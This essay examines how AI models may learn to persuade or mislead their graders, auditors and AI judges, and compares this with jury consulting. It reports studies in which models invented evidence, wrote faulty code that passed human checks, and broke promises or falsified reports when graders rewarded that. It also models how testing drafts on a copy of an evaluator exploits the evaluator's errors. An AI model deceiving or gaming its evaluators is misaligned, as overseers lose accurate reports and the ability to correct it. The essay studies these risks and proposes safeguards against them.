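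Judge Alsup worried in *Oracle v. Google* that lawyers would build arguments around a juror's favorite book. Experiments on tailoring measure how much a persuader gains from knowing such personal facts, although most use more ordinary ones.

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known experiment, in which 900 people debated questions such as whether students should wear uniforms. Each person argued an assigned side for about ten minutes against another person or GPT-4. In half the conditions, the opponent knew the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and politics. The researchers compared the odds that people agreed more with their opponent afterward with the odds in debates between two people who had no personal information about each other.

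| Opponent | Change in odds of greater agreement | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Person with personal information | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |
| GPT-4 without it | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| GPT-4 with it | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |

When GPT-4 with personal information and a human opponent were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4 percent of the time. This figure comes from its 81.2 percent higher odds, which correspond to 1.812 to 1.

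Only the last row differs reliably from the baseline. Every row is a comparison with human debaters, though, so the table does not show whether the personal information made GPT-4 more persuasive. Measuring the effect of tailoring requires comparing GPT-4 with the information against GPT-4 without it. The original article made that comparison and reported a significant difference (*P* = 0.04). In September 2026, *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) withdrew that result because of a calculation error. The corrected difference is +48.7 percent, with an interval from −2.9 to +127.6 percent (*P* = 0.07), so tailoring may have helped a great deal or not at all.

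Hackenburg's 2025 experiments had far more participants and give a much more precise estimate. They tested three kinds of personalization: adding people's own explanations of their views to the prompt, training models on personal data, and selecting replies with a model given each person's profile. On average, these methods added 0.43 points of persuasion, with an interval from 0.22 to 0.64, and no method added more than one point in any experiment. The average gain is about the same as the gain associated with one or two extra factual claims.

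The two sets of results are compatible, because Salvi's interval is wide enough to include a small effect. The larger experiments should count for more, so the best current estimate is that knowing a person's background makes a model slightly more persuasive.

The difference may not be entirely due to chance, though. Salvi's GPT-4 wrote only one or two sentences at each stage, so it had room for few arguments, and personal information could have helped it choose them. A model that makes 25 claims can cover most of the arguments that might appeal to anyone. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) mention a similar idea as one possible reason why more claims persuade more people. If that is right, personal information would help a lawyer with twenty minutes for a closing argument more than it would help a chatbot with no limit. Researchers could test this by giving the slowed-down AI personal information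 about half of the people it talks to.

A bad guess about the audience can also make a message less persuasive. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports two experiments with donation appeals. Messages fitted to the reader raised more money than generic ones in only one experiment, but messages fitted to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both. A lawyer speaks to all the jurors at once, so an appeal fitted to one of them is bound to suit some of the others badly.

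All of these experiments measured what a persuader gains from facts collected beforehand. Any chatbot can also respond to what people tell it during the conversation, which may partly explain why conversations persuade more than fixed messages. Lawyers get similar feedback from shadow jurors, but with a day's delay and from people who are not on the jury.

### How training can teach a model to please its grader

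In the cases described so far, someone deliberately set up a model to persuade. A model can also learn to win over an evaluator as a side effect of training, without being told to. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the kinds of answers that scored well more likely. This resembles the loop for opening statements, except that it improves the model itself instead of a single speech.

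Problems arise when the grader makes mistakes. Suppose 60 percent of a model's answers are correct, and the grader approves 90 percent of the correct answers and 40 percent of the wrong ones. The overall approval rate is 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 40 = 70 percent. Getting more answers right would raise that rate, but so would making the wrong answers more convincing. If the grader approved 65 percent of the wrong answers, overall approval would rise to 80 percent with no gain in accuracy. The training software receives only the score, so it can't distinguish between the two kinds of improvement.

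In an early demonstration, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models on rewards designed to imitate human approval. People then had three minutes to check an answer about a long text, or ten minutes to check a computer program. Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after training, while the models' accuracy hardly changed. In one version of the text task, people accepted 41 percent of the wrong answers before training and 65 percent afterward. The models had learned to invent supporting evidence and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests people tend to run.

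Those models are long out of date, and the checkers had little time. The study also did not show whether the models had learned a few tricks that happen to work on hurried people or had learned to work out what a grader wants and supply it. The second would be more worrying because it would carry over to new graders, and it is also closer to what a jury consultant does.

A model that serves its users and one that serves its grader behave identically whenever the same response satisfies both, so they are hard to tell apart by watching what they do. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) presents a way to distinguish them. The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, worked with copies of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of a training run that aimed only at ability and included no safety training.

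1. The researchers wrote thousands of fictional articles, memos and manuals in which the grader preferred one style of computer code and users preferred another.
2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents, and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed.
3. Both copies then did the same programming tasks. If a copy's style followed the grader's supposed preference in both cases, its behavior depended on what it had learned about the grader.

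The grader's and users' preferences had to conflict, because in trials where they didn't, models treated one party's preference as a clue to what the others wanted. The method usually identified the right party when tested on models deliberately trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership, though it often failed for the model trained to please users.

Across 14 sets of tasks, copies from later in the training run sided with the grader more strongly than earlier ones. When the documents pitted users against OpenAI's leadership, with no grader involved, behavior changed much less over the run. So training seems to have increased the grader's influence in particular.

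The most striking test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then found it could finish the job only by breaking the promise. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty; in the other, their preferences were swapped.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
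|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The documents about the grader multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about two early in training and by nearly 70 later on. The copy from later in training kept its promises when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty, so an evaluator who saw only those tests would have judged it trustworthy. The same pattern appeared in a task where the model could falsify official reports.

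The increase was small or uncertain in two of the four main sets of programming tasks. The documents also seem to have made the models think more about honesty in general, since both early copies broke the promise less often than they had before reading anything. Unlike these copies, the released version of o3 went through safety training. But the researchers tested several other explanations, such as later copies remembering the documents better, and found that none accounted for the results.

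A model that has learned to cheat on tests also becomes more responsive to graders' preferences in general. Højmark and colleagues examined a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to cheat on programming tests. They found that 86 percent of its coding choices depended on the grader's supposed preference, up from 33 percent in the original model. The same kind of training raised the figure from 2 to 15 percent in another model, Kimi K2.5.

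Højmark and colleagues avoided simply telling a model in its instructions what the grader prefers, because capable models can recognize such a setup as a test. In one example, a model chose to follow the users' preference over the grader's because, according to its written reasoning, graders would reward that choice.

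## Applying courtroom limits to AI that persuades an evaluator

A jury consultant can test an argument on hundreds of mock jurors but not on the jurors who will decide the case. A model in training has no such restriction, because the grader who scores its practice answers is the evaluator it is being trained to satisfy. Other courtroom conditions may also be missing when an AI system tries to persuade someone, but this varies, as three cases show.

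1. **A human grader.** A contractor reads a model's answers and scores them, and the developer trains the model on the scores.
2. **An auditor or regulator.** An AI developer has an agent write its safety report and answer an auditor's questions about it.
3. **An AI judge.** The carpenter and the manufacturer take the saw dispute to an arbitration service where a model decides, and each side sends an AI advocate.

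### Which conditions hold

Jury consulting is tolerable largely because of the six conditions in the first column of this table. The entries for AI are the author's inferences from how these systems usually work.

| Condition | Jury trial | Human grader | Auditor or regulator | AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An opponent with similar tools | If both sides can pay | No | Rarely | If both sides have good advocates |
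| An open channel | Yes | Only the developer sees it | Often confidential | If the parties exchange submissions |
| A neutral referee | Yes | No | Partly | If the arbitration service is independent |
| No private contact | Yes | No | No | Only if neither side can query the judge alone |
| No covert watching | Mostly | Software records every score, but graders know this | The agent can study past reports and emails | A party may be able to study a copy |
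| Testing only on stand-ins | Yes | No | Usually | Not if the judge can be copied or queried |

The human grader has the least protection. If an answer cites an invented source, no opponent points this out. The developer can't check every answer, and it also wants a model that scores well. A lawyer learns little from a single verdict, but graders may score thousands of answers, and the training software uses every score.

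An auditor also hears only one side, but has powers that jurors lack. A juror who wonders about the missing guard can only hope that a lawyer brings it up. An auditor can demand the test results, question an engineer and come back next month. These powers partly make up for the missing opponent if the auditor uses them rather than relying on the agent's summary. An auditor whom the developer pays and can replace has less reason than a regulator to press hard.

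The arbitration most resembles a court because each side has an advocate and the service can require them to exchange submissions. But if the judge is a commercially available model, the manufacturer can test a hundred versions of its argument on that model the night before, and the model will keep no memory of them. Trial lawyers can't rehearse in front of the actual jurors.

### What a rehearsal before the real evaluator is worth

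A simple model with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose an evaluator's score for a draft equals the draft's true quality plus the evaluator's error. Quality and error vary independently from draft to draft, and each follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The best-scoring of 100 drafts is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, which is 2.51 × √2 ≈ 3.55 points. Quality and error contribute equally to that lead, so the winning draft's true quality is only about 1.77 points above average.

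Now suppose the persuader tests the drafts on a stand-in whose errors have a correlation of *r* with the real evaluator's. (Here *r* describes only the errors, whereas in the earlier formula for opening statements it described how well the stand-in's scores matched the real effects.) The chosen draft is still 1.77 points better in quality, but only 1.77 × *r* points of the error carry over to the real evaluator.

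| Stand-in | Gain in true quality | Gain from the evaluator's error | Share of the gain that is error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated errors (*r* = 0) | 1.77 | 0 | 0% |
| Somewhat similar (*r* = 0.3) | 1.77 | 0.53 | 23% |
| Similar (*r* = 0.6) | 1.77 | 1.06 | 38% |
| The evaluator itself, or an exact copy (*r* = 1) | 1.77 | 1.77 | 50% |

In this model, testing drafts on a stand-in whose errors are unrelated to the real evaluator's helps the persuader find a better draft, and the real evaluator is no more mistaken about that draft than about any other. This is a reason to let lawyers use mock juries but keep lawyers away from the real jury.

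The result is worse when the facts are fixed. A grader who sees the best of 100 computer programs may get a more useful program, but an auditor wants to know whether a system is safe, and rewriting the report doesn't change that. If all 100 drafts describe the same system, they differ only in how far they mislead the auditor, and the best-scoring draft's 2.51-point gain is entirely error. A system two points less safe than a competitor's would then score about half a point higher on average, if the competitor submitted its first draft.

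The model is probably too optimistic about quality as well, because it excludes cases where a higher score comes with worse work. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), which studies software that optimizes against a biased AI judge, cites earlier experiments in which the score kept rising while true quality fell. Training can also go much further than choosing among 100 drafts, because each round makes the next drafts better at getting high scores from the grader.

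How close *r* comes to 1 depends on the evaluator. Nobody can copy a human auditor, and a simulated one may be as unreliable as the simulated jurors were. For an AI judge that a party can copy and query, *r* is below 1 only if the party guesses the judge's instructions wrong or the judge's answers vary by chance.

A party may gain an advantage even without access to the judge. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models that graded other models' answers. A grading model tended to accept a wrong answer when it would have made the same mistake, so it overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company or family. It also underrated more accurate models. If the manufacturer's advocate and the arbitrator come from the same developer, the arbitrator may overlook the advocate's mistakes more often than the carpenter's. The arbitration service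 should at least tell both sides which model family will decide the case.

### Isn't this just good communication?

People who explain things well adapt the explanation to the listener. A doctor describes an operation differently to a surgeon than to a frightened patient, and nobody calls this manipulation. Similarly, an auditor trained in statistics may want confidence intervals, while a lawyer at the same agency may want to know which rule applies. If an AI agent gave them both the same forty-page report, both would probably do worse work.

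European officials accept much of this argument. The EU's AI Act bans some manipulative uses of AI, and the European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* distinguish them from lawful persuasion. The Commission says persuasion may appeal to emotion as well as reason, but is open about its aims, gives accurate information and leaves people able to judge for themselves. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* cites a passage in the guidelines that describes AI-personalized advertising as "not inherently manipulative".

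The objection holds for explanations that help people understand, but an agent that learns from experience will use whatever persuades its evaluator. Suppose it notices that one auditor never opens the appendices and starts putting its failed tests there. Every sentence in the report may be true, but the agent has tailored the report so that this auditor won't see the failures.

To distinguish the two kinds of fitting, developers could give graders a set of answers, half of them wrong, with either a standard explanation or one fitted to the grader. If fitting is good communication, graders who see the fitted explanations should accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. If they accept more of both, fitting increases approval without improving judgment. The small models that learned to mislead human checkers would have failed this test. For an audit, researchers could plant known faults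 in a test system and count how many the auditors find with each kind of report.

This test also doesn't depend on what the agent intended. A fitted explanation that helps auditors find more faults is welcome even if the agent produced it only to score well.

### Limiting queries

An arbitration service could forbid parties to consult the judge outside the hearing, or allow each side only a few trial runs. In the model with fixed facts, cutting the number of drafts from 100 to 10 would by itself reduce the gain from error only from 2.51 to 1.54 points. Halving the gain would require a limit of about six drafts.

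A limit is also easy to get around if the judge is a public model with some added instructions. The manufacturer could query the public version, guess at the instructions and get most of the benefit. A limit works better if the service trains its own judge and keeps it private.

Developers can't limit a grader's scores in the same way, because training depends on them. But they can keep a separate group of graders whose scores they never use in training. If approval rises among the training graders but not the separate group, the model has probably learned the training graders' weaknesses. Hurried people tend to miss the same things, so the separate group would share some of those weaknesses. It should therefore also have more time and better tools.

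### Changing or hiding the evaluator

A service could average the scores of a panel of models instead of using one AI judge. The figures below again assume fixed facts and 100 drafts.

| Who decides | Gain from error |
|---|---|
| One model that the persuader can test on | 2.51 |
| Average of five such models, errors correlated at 0.5 | 1.94 |
| Average of five such models, unrelated errors | 1.12 |
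| One model it can't test on, errors correlated at 0.5 with the stand-in's | 1.25 |

A panel helps a lot only if its members make different mistakes. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) explains that an error shared by the whole panel shifts the average without causing disagreement. If all five models overrate a confident tone, they will agree and nobody will notice the problem. The paper advises measuring how strongly the errors are related, using answers from a model trained against the panel. Judges with different names or developers are not necessarily independent. It also warns that a judge's accuracy on an ordinary benchmark is a poor guide to its accuracy on answers optimized to win its approval.

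Diverse panels can still improve on a single judge. The same paper cites 2024 research in which a jury of smaller models from different families outperformed one large model on several benchmarks.

If the manufacturer can test drafts on all five judges, a service gains nothing in this model by choosing one at random and keeping the choice secret. The manufacturer would pick the draft with the best average score, and the chosen judge would be misled by 1.94 points on average, the same as the whole panel. Secrecy helps when the persuader has no access to the model that decides. In the table, one judge the manufacturer has never queried is harder to fool than a panel of five similar judges it has queried.

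Rotating evaluators is simpler when they are people. An audit firm can send a different team each year, which makes what the agent learned about the last team less useful. But the new team knows less about the developer's systems, so it may miss faults that experienced auditors would have found. A second team could instead check a random sample of the first team's conclusions without seeing the agent's explanations.

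### Keeping the rejected drafts

Lawyers can usually keep their rejected arguments secret as work product. That protection is harder to justify when a developer is supposed to tell a regulator what it knows about a system's dangers. A regulator could therefore require the agent to keep every draft, every score from a stand-in, and a list of what it read about the auditor. In *Oracle v. Google*, Judge Alsup proposed similar records of the lawyers' searches about jurors.

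An auditor has no time to read 100 drafts, but software could give the auditor a list of factual claims that appear in the rejected drafts but not in the final report. If sixty drafts mentioned a failed shutdown test and the final report left it out, the auditor would know to ask about that test first.

A log would reveal less if the agent chose its wording before writing anything down. A model that has learned from thousands of earlier scores may produce the reassuring version on its first try, so the log would contain only one draft and no sign of a search. Logs are therefore more useful for detecting a search for persuasive wording during the audit than for detecting habits learned in training. Logging could also lead developers to withhold worrying results from the agent, so the auditor needs access to the original test data too.

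### Adding an opponent

An opposing advocate can tell the evaluator what the first one left out and can also cancel out the benefit of searching for the best draft. Suppose the carpenter's case is one point stronger than the manufacturer's on its merits. The judge's score for each side's submission has a separate error, again with a standard deviation of 1, and the higher score wins.

| Who tests 100 drafts on the judge | Chance that the carpenter wins |
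|---|---|
| Neither side | 76% |
| Both sides | 95% |
| Only the carpenter | More than 99% |
| Only the manufacturer | 8% |

When both sides search equally hard, the stronger case wins more often than when neither does. A single draft may be lucky or unlucky, but the best of 100 drafts is nearly always lucky, and by about the same amount for each side, so the outcome depends more on the merits. If only the manufacturer can search, it usually wins even when its case is weaker. An arbitration service that can't prevent test queries might therefore do better to give both sides the same free access than to announce a ban that only the honest side obeys.

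This conclusion depends on both sides having equally good material to search through. A side willing to mislead may have more to choose from. If the errors in the manufacturer's drafts had a standard deviation of 1.5, its best draft would gain 3.76 points, against the carpenter's 2.51. The difference would overcome the carpenter's one-point lead, so the manufacturer would win more often than not. Equal access should therefore come with a way to punish false statements, as courts have.

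For graders, a developer could train a second model to look for faults in the first model's answers and reward it only for faults that a careful human confirms. For audits, the regulator could pay an outside team to argue that the system is unsafe, with the same access to data and computing power as the developer's agent. This would be expensive, but an opponent who can only read the finished report is in much the same position as the carpenter without a consultant. Nobody seems to have tested how large the difference in resources can be before an opponent stops being useful. Researchers could test this by planting faults and varying that difference.

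### France's ban on profiling judges

France has made it a crime to profile its human judges. In 2018 its lower house of parliament was considering a bill to put court decisions online, normally with the judges' names. The Assemblée nationale's *Amendement n° 1425* (2018) added a ban on reusing the identity of judges and court clerks to evaluate, analyze, compare or predict how they do their jobs. The sponsors wanted to stop anyone from ranking judges, for example by saying that one was harsher than another or sided with women more often than with men.

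The ban became part of Article 33 of the 2019 justice reform. Violators can face up to five years in prison and a fine of €300,000. The law, as translated in ABA Journal's *France bans publishing of judicial analytics and prompts criminal penalty*, covers "any reuse" with a forbidden purpose or result, not only publishing. A law firm's private profile of a judge would therefore seem to be illegal too.

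The blogger pommedeterresautee developed SupraLegem, a side project that analyzed French court decisions. An official report on publishing such decisions mentioned the project in a footnote, and the blogger describes the report in *Rapport Cadiet to Article 33*. Officials warned in the report that statistics on individual judges could lead to personal campaigns against them and to forum shopping, in which a litigant picks the court with the most favorable judge. They also feared that people would lose confidence in the courts if they thought the result depended on who heard the case. The blogger agrees that publishing judges' names added nothing to SupraLegem's kind of analysis.

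In *How a side project became a crime in France*, the same developer, pommedeterresautee, objects that anyone may read the decisions, with the judges' names on them, but may go to prison for counting how each judge decided. In *France's Controversial Judge Data Ban* (2019), Artificial Lawyer called it ironic that the ban grew out of an effort to make the courts more open, and expected France to change the law eventually. According to an Assemblée nationale document, the official report had recommended a milder option, in which the state would regulate predictive tools through transparency, light supervision and certification.

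The critics have the better argument. If a judge treats men and women differently, the public should be able to find out, but the French law makes it a crime to count the judge's decisions to check. Benforado's proposal for a court unit that looks for patterns in judges' decisions would also be hard to reconcile with the law. The ban probably favors established lawyers too. A lawyer who has appeared before a judge fifty times knows her habits without a database, but a newcomer is not allowed to look them up.

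A narrower rule might still be useful for AI systems. Developers could remove graders' identities from training data, which would be easy and would stop a model from learning what each grader likes. A regulator could forbid a developer's agent from collecting information about individual auditors, and check the agent's logs for violations. Neither measure would prevent outsiders from studying whether graders or auditors are biased.

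Banning the profiling of an AI judge would be a mistake, because people need to test it on thousands of cases to find out whether it treats similar parties alike. The test results would also show litigants how to exploit the judge, so the service running it could let independent researchers do the testing, then fix the faults they find before publishing the details. The French law probably would not apply to an AI judge, since it protects the identities of judges and clerks.

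Profiling bans also address a smaller problem than repeated testing on the evaluator. In the largest experiments, giving a model information about a person made it only slightly more persuasive. Repeated testing could increase its persuasiveness far more, without any personal data.

### What the EU AI Act covers

Article 5 of the AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". Under the European Commission's guidelines, the ban applies only if four conditions hold together:

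1. Someone places the system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses one of the forbidden techniques.
3. The technique has the aim or effect of seriously impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide differently.
4. The decision causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

The fine can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Because the fines are so high, the Commission wants authorities to interpret the ban narrowly.

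The ban can apply even if nobody intended the system to manipulate people. According to the guidelines, a model may learn to manipulate because doing so earns it higher scores from human graders. The Commission also gives the example of a system that detects an evaluation, stops its bad behavior and resumes it afterward, and says this may be prohibited if significant harm is reasonably likely. The o3 copies did something similar when they kept or broke their promises depending on what they had learned the grader rewarded.

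A second part of the Act classifies certain uses of AI as "high-risk". Developers may still sell systems for these uses, but must meet requirements on accuracy, human oversight and other matters. One high-risk use is helping a court interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) exclude tools for the parties and their lawyers, who do not act on a court's behalf. If the saw case were in a European court, a tool that drafted the judgment would be high-risk, but the manufacturer's program for writing and testing a hundred arguments would not be.

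Arbitration counts when the result binds at least one party, so a model that helped an arbitrator decide the saw dispute would be covered. Regulators such as competition and data protection authorities don't count as courts. The table applies these rules to the three cases. Its entries are again the author's inferences, and no court has ruled on any of them.

| Case | Article 5 | High-risk category for courts |
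|---|---|---|
| Human grader | Perhaps, if the model goes on to deceive users and harms them | No |
| Auditor or regulator | Perhaps, if deception hides a serious danger | No |
| AI judge | Probably not, if no person is deceived | Covers the judge but not the advocates |

The last row shows a gap in Article 5, which protects people's ability to decide. If the manufacturer's advocate deceives an AI judge and no human reviews the decision, the carpenter may lose his case even though no person's judgment has been impaired. Adding a human reviewer could bring the deception back within the ban. The reviewer might also catch it, since a person is likely to make different errors from the model. According to the draft guidelines, 2025 amendments to EU law already give parties to consumer disputes a right to be told about automated decisions and to ask for human review.

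The Act treats persuasion of voters more strictly. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Administration of justice and democratic processes*, a chatbot that talks to voters to win support for a candidate is high-risk, but a program that drafts slogans for party staff to review and deliver is not. Lawmakers could adopt the same distinction for other evaluators, so that an agent that answered a regulator's questions directly would face stricter rules than software that helped a human employee draft a reply. The distinction makes some sense, because conversation persuades people more than a fixed message does, and because a human who delivers the message can be held responsible for it. But it would not stop a program from testing a hundred slogans before someone delivers the best one.

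The ban in Article 5 has applied since February 2025. The high-risk rules for courts and elections start on 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The Commission may still change its draft guidelines on which AI systems count as high-risk. It consulted on them from 19 May to 23 June 2026, according to William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026).

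### What developers have promised

AI companies also set their own policies, which they revise often. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the severe risks that its Preparedness Framework tracks. It said it would handle persuasion through its usage rules and its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave. That September, Google DeepMind instead added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. The addition covers models that could substantially change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes settings and cause harm on a severe scale. A model that talks one grader into a higher score falls far below that threshold, even if the behavior later spreads to millions of conversations.

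A more useful promise, and one that is easy to check, would be for a developer to publish the share of grader-approved answers that are wrong, both before and after training. To measure this, it would give a random sample of the approved answers to experts with plenty of time to check them. If graders approve more answers after training and experts find that a larger share of those are wrong, the model has improved more at persuading its graders than at doing the work.
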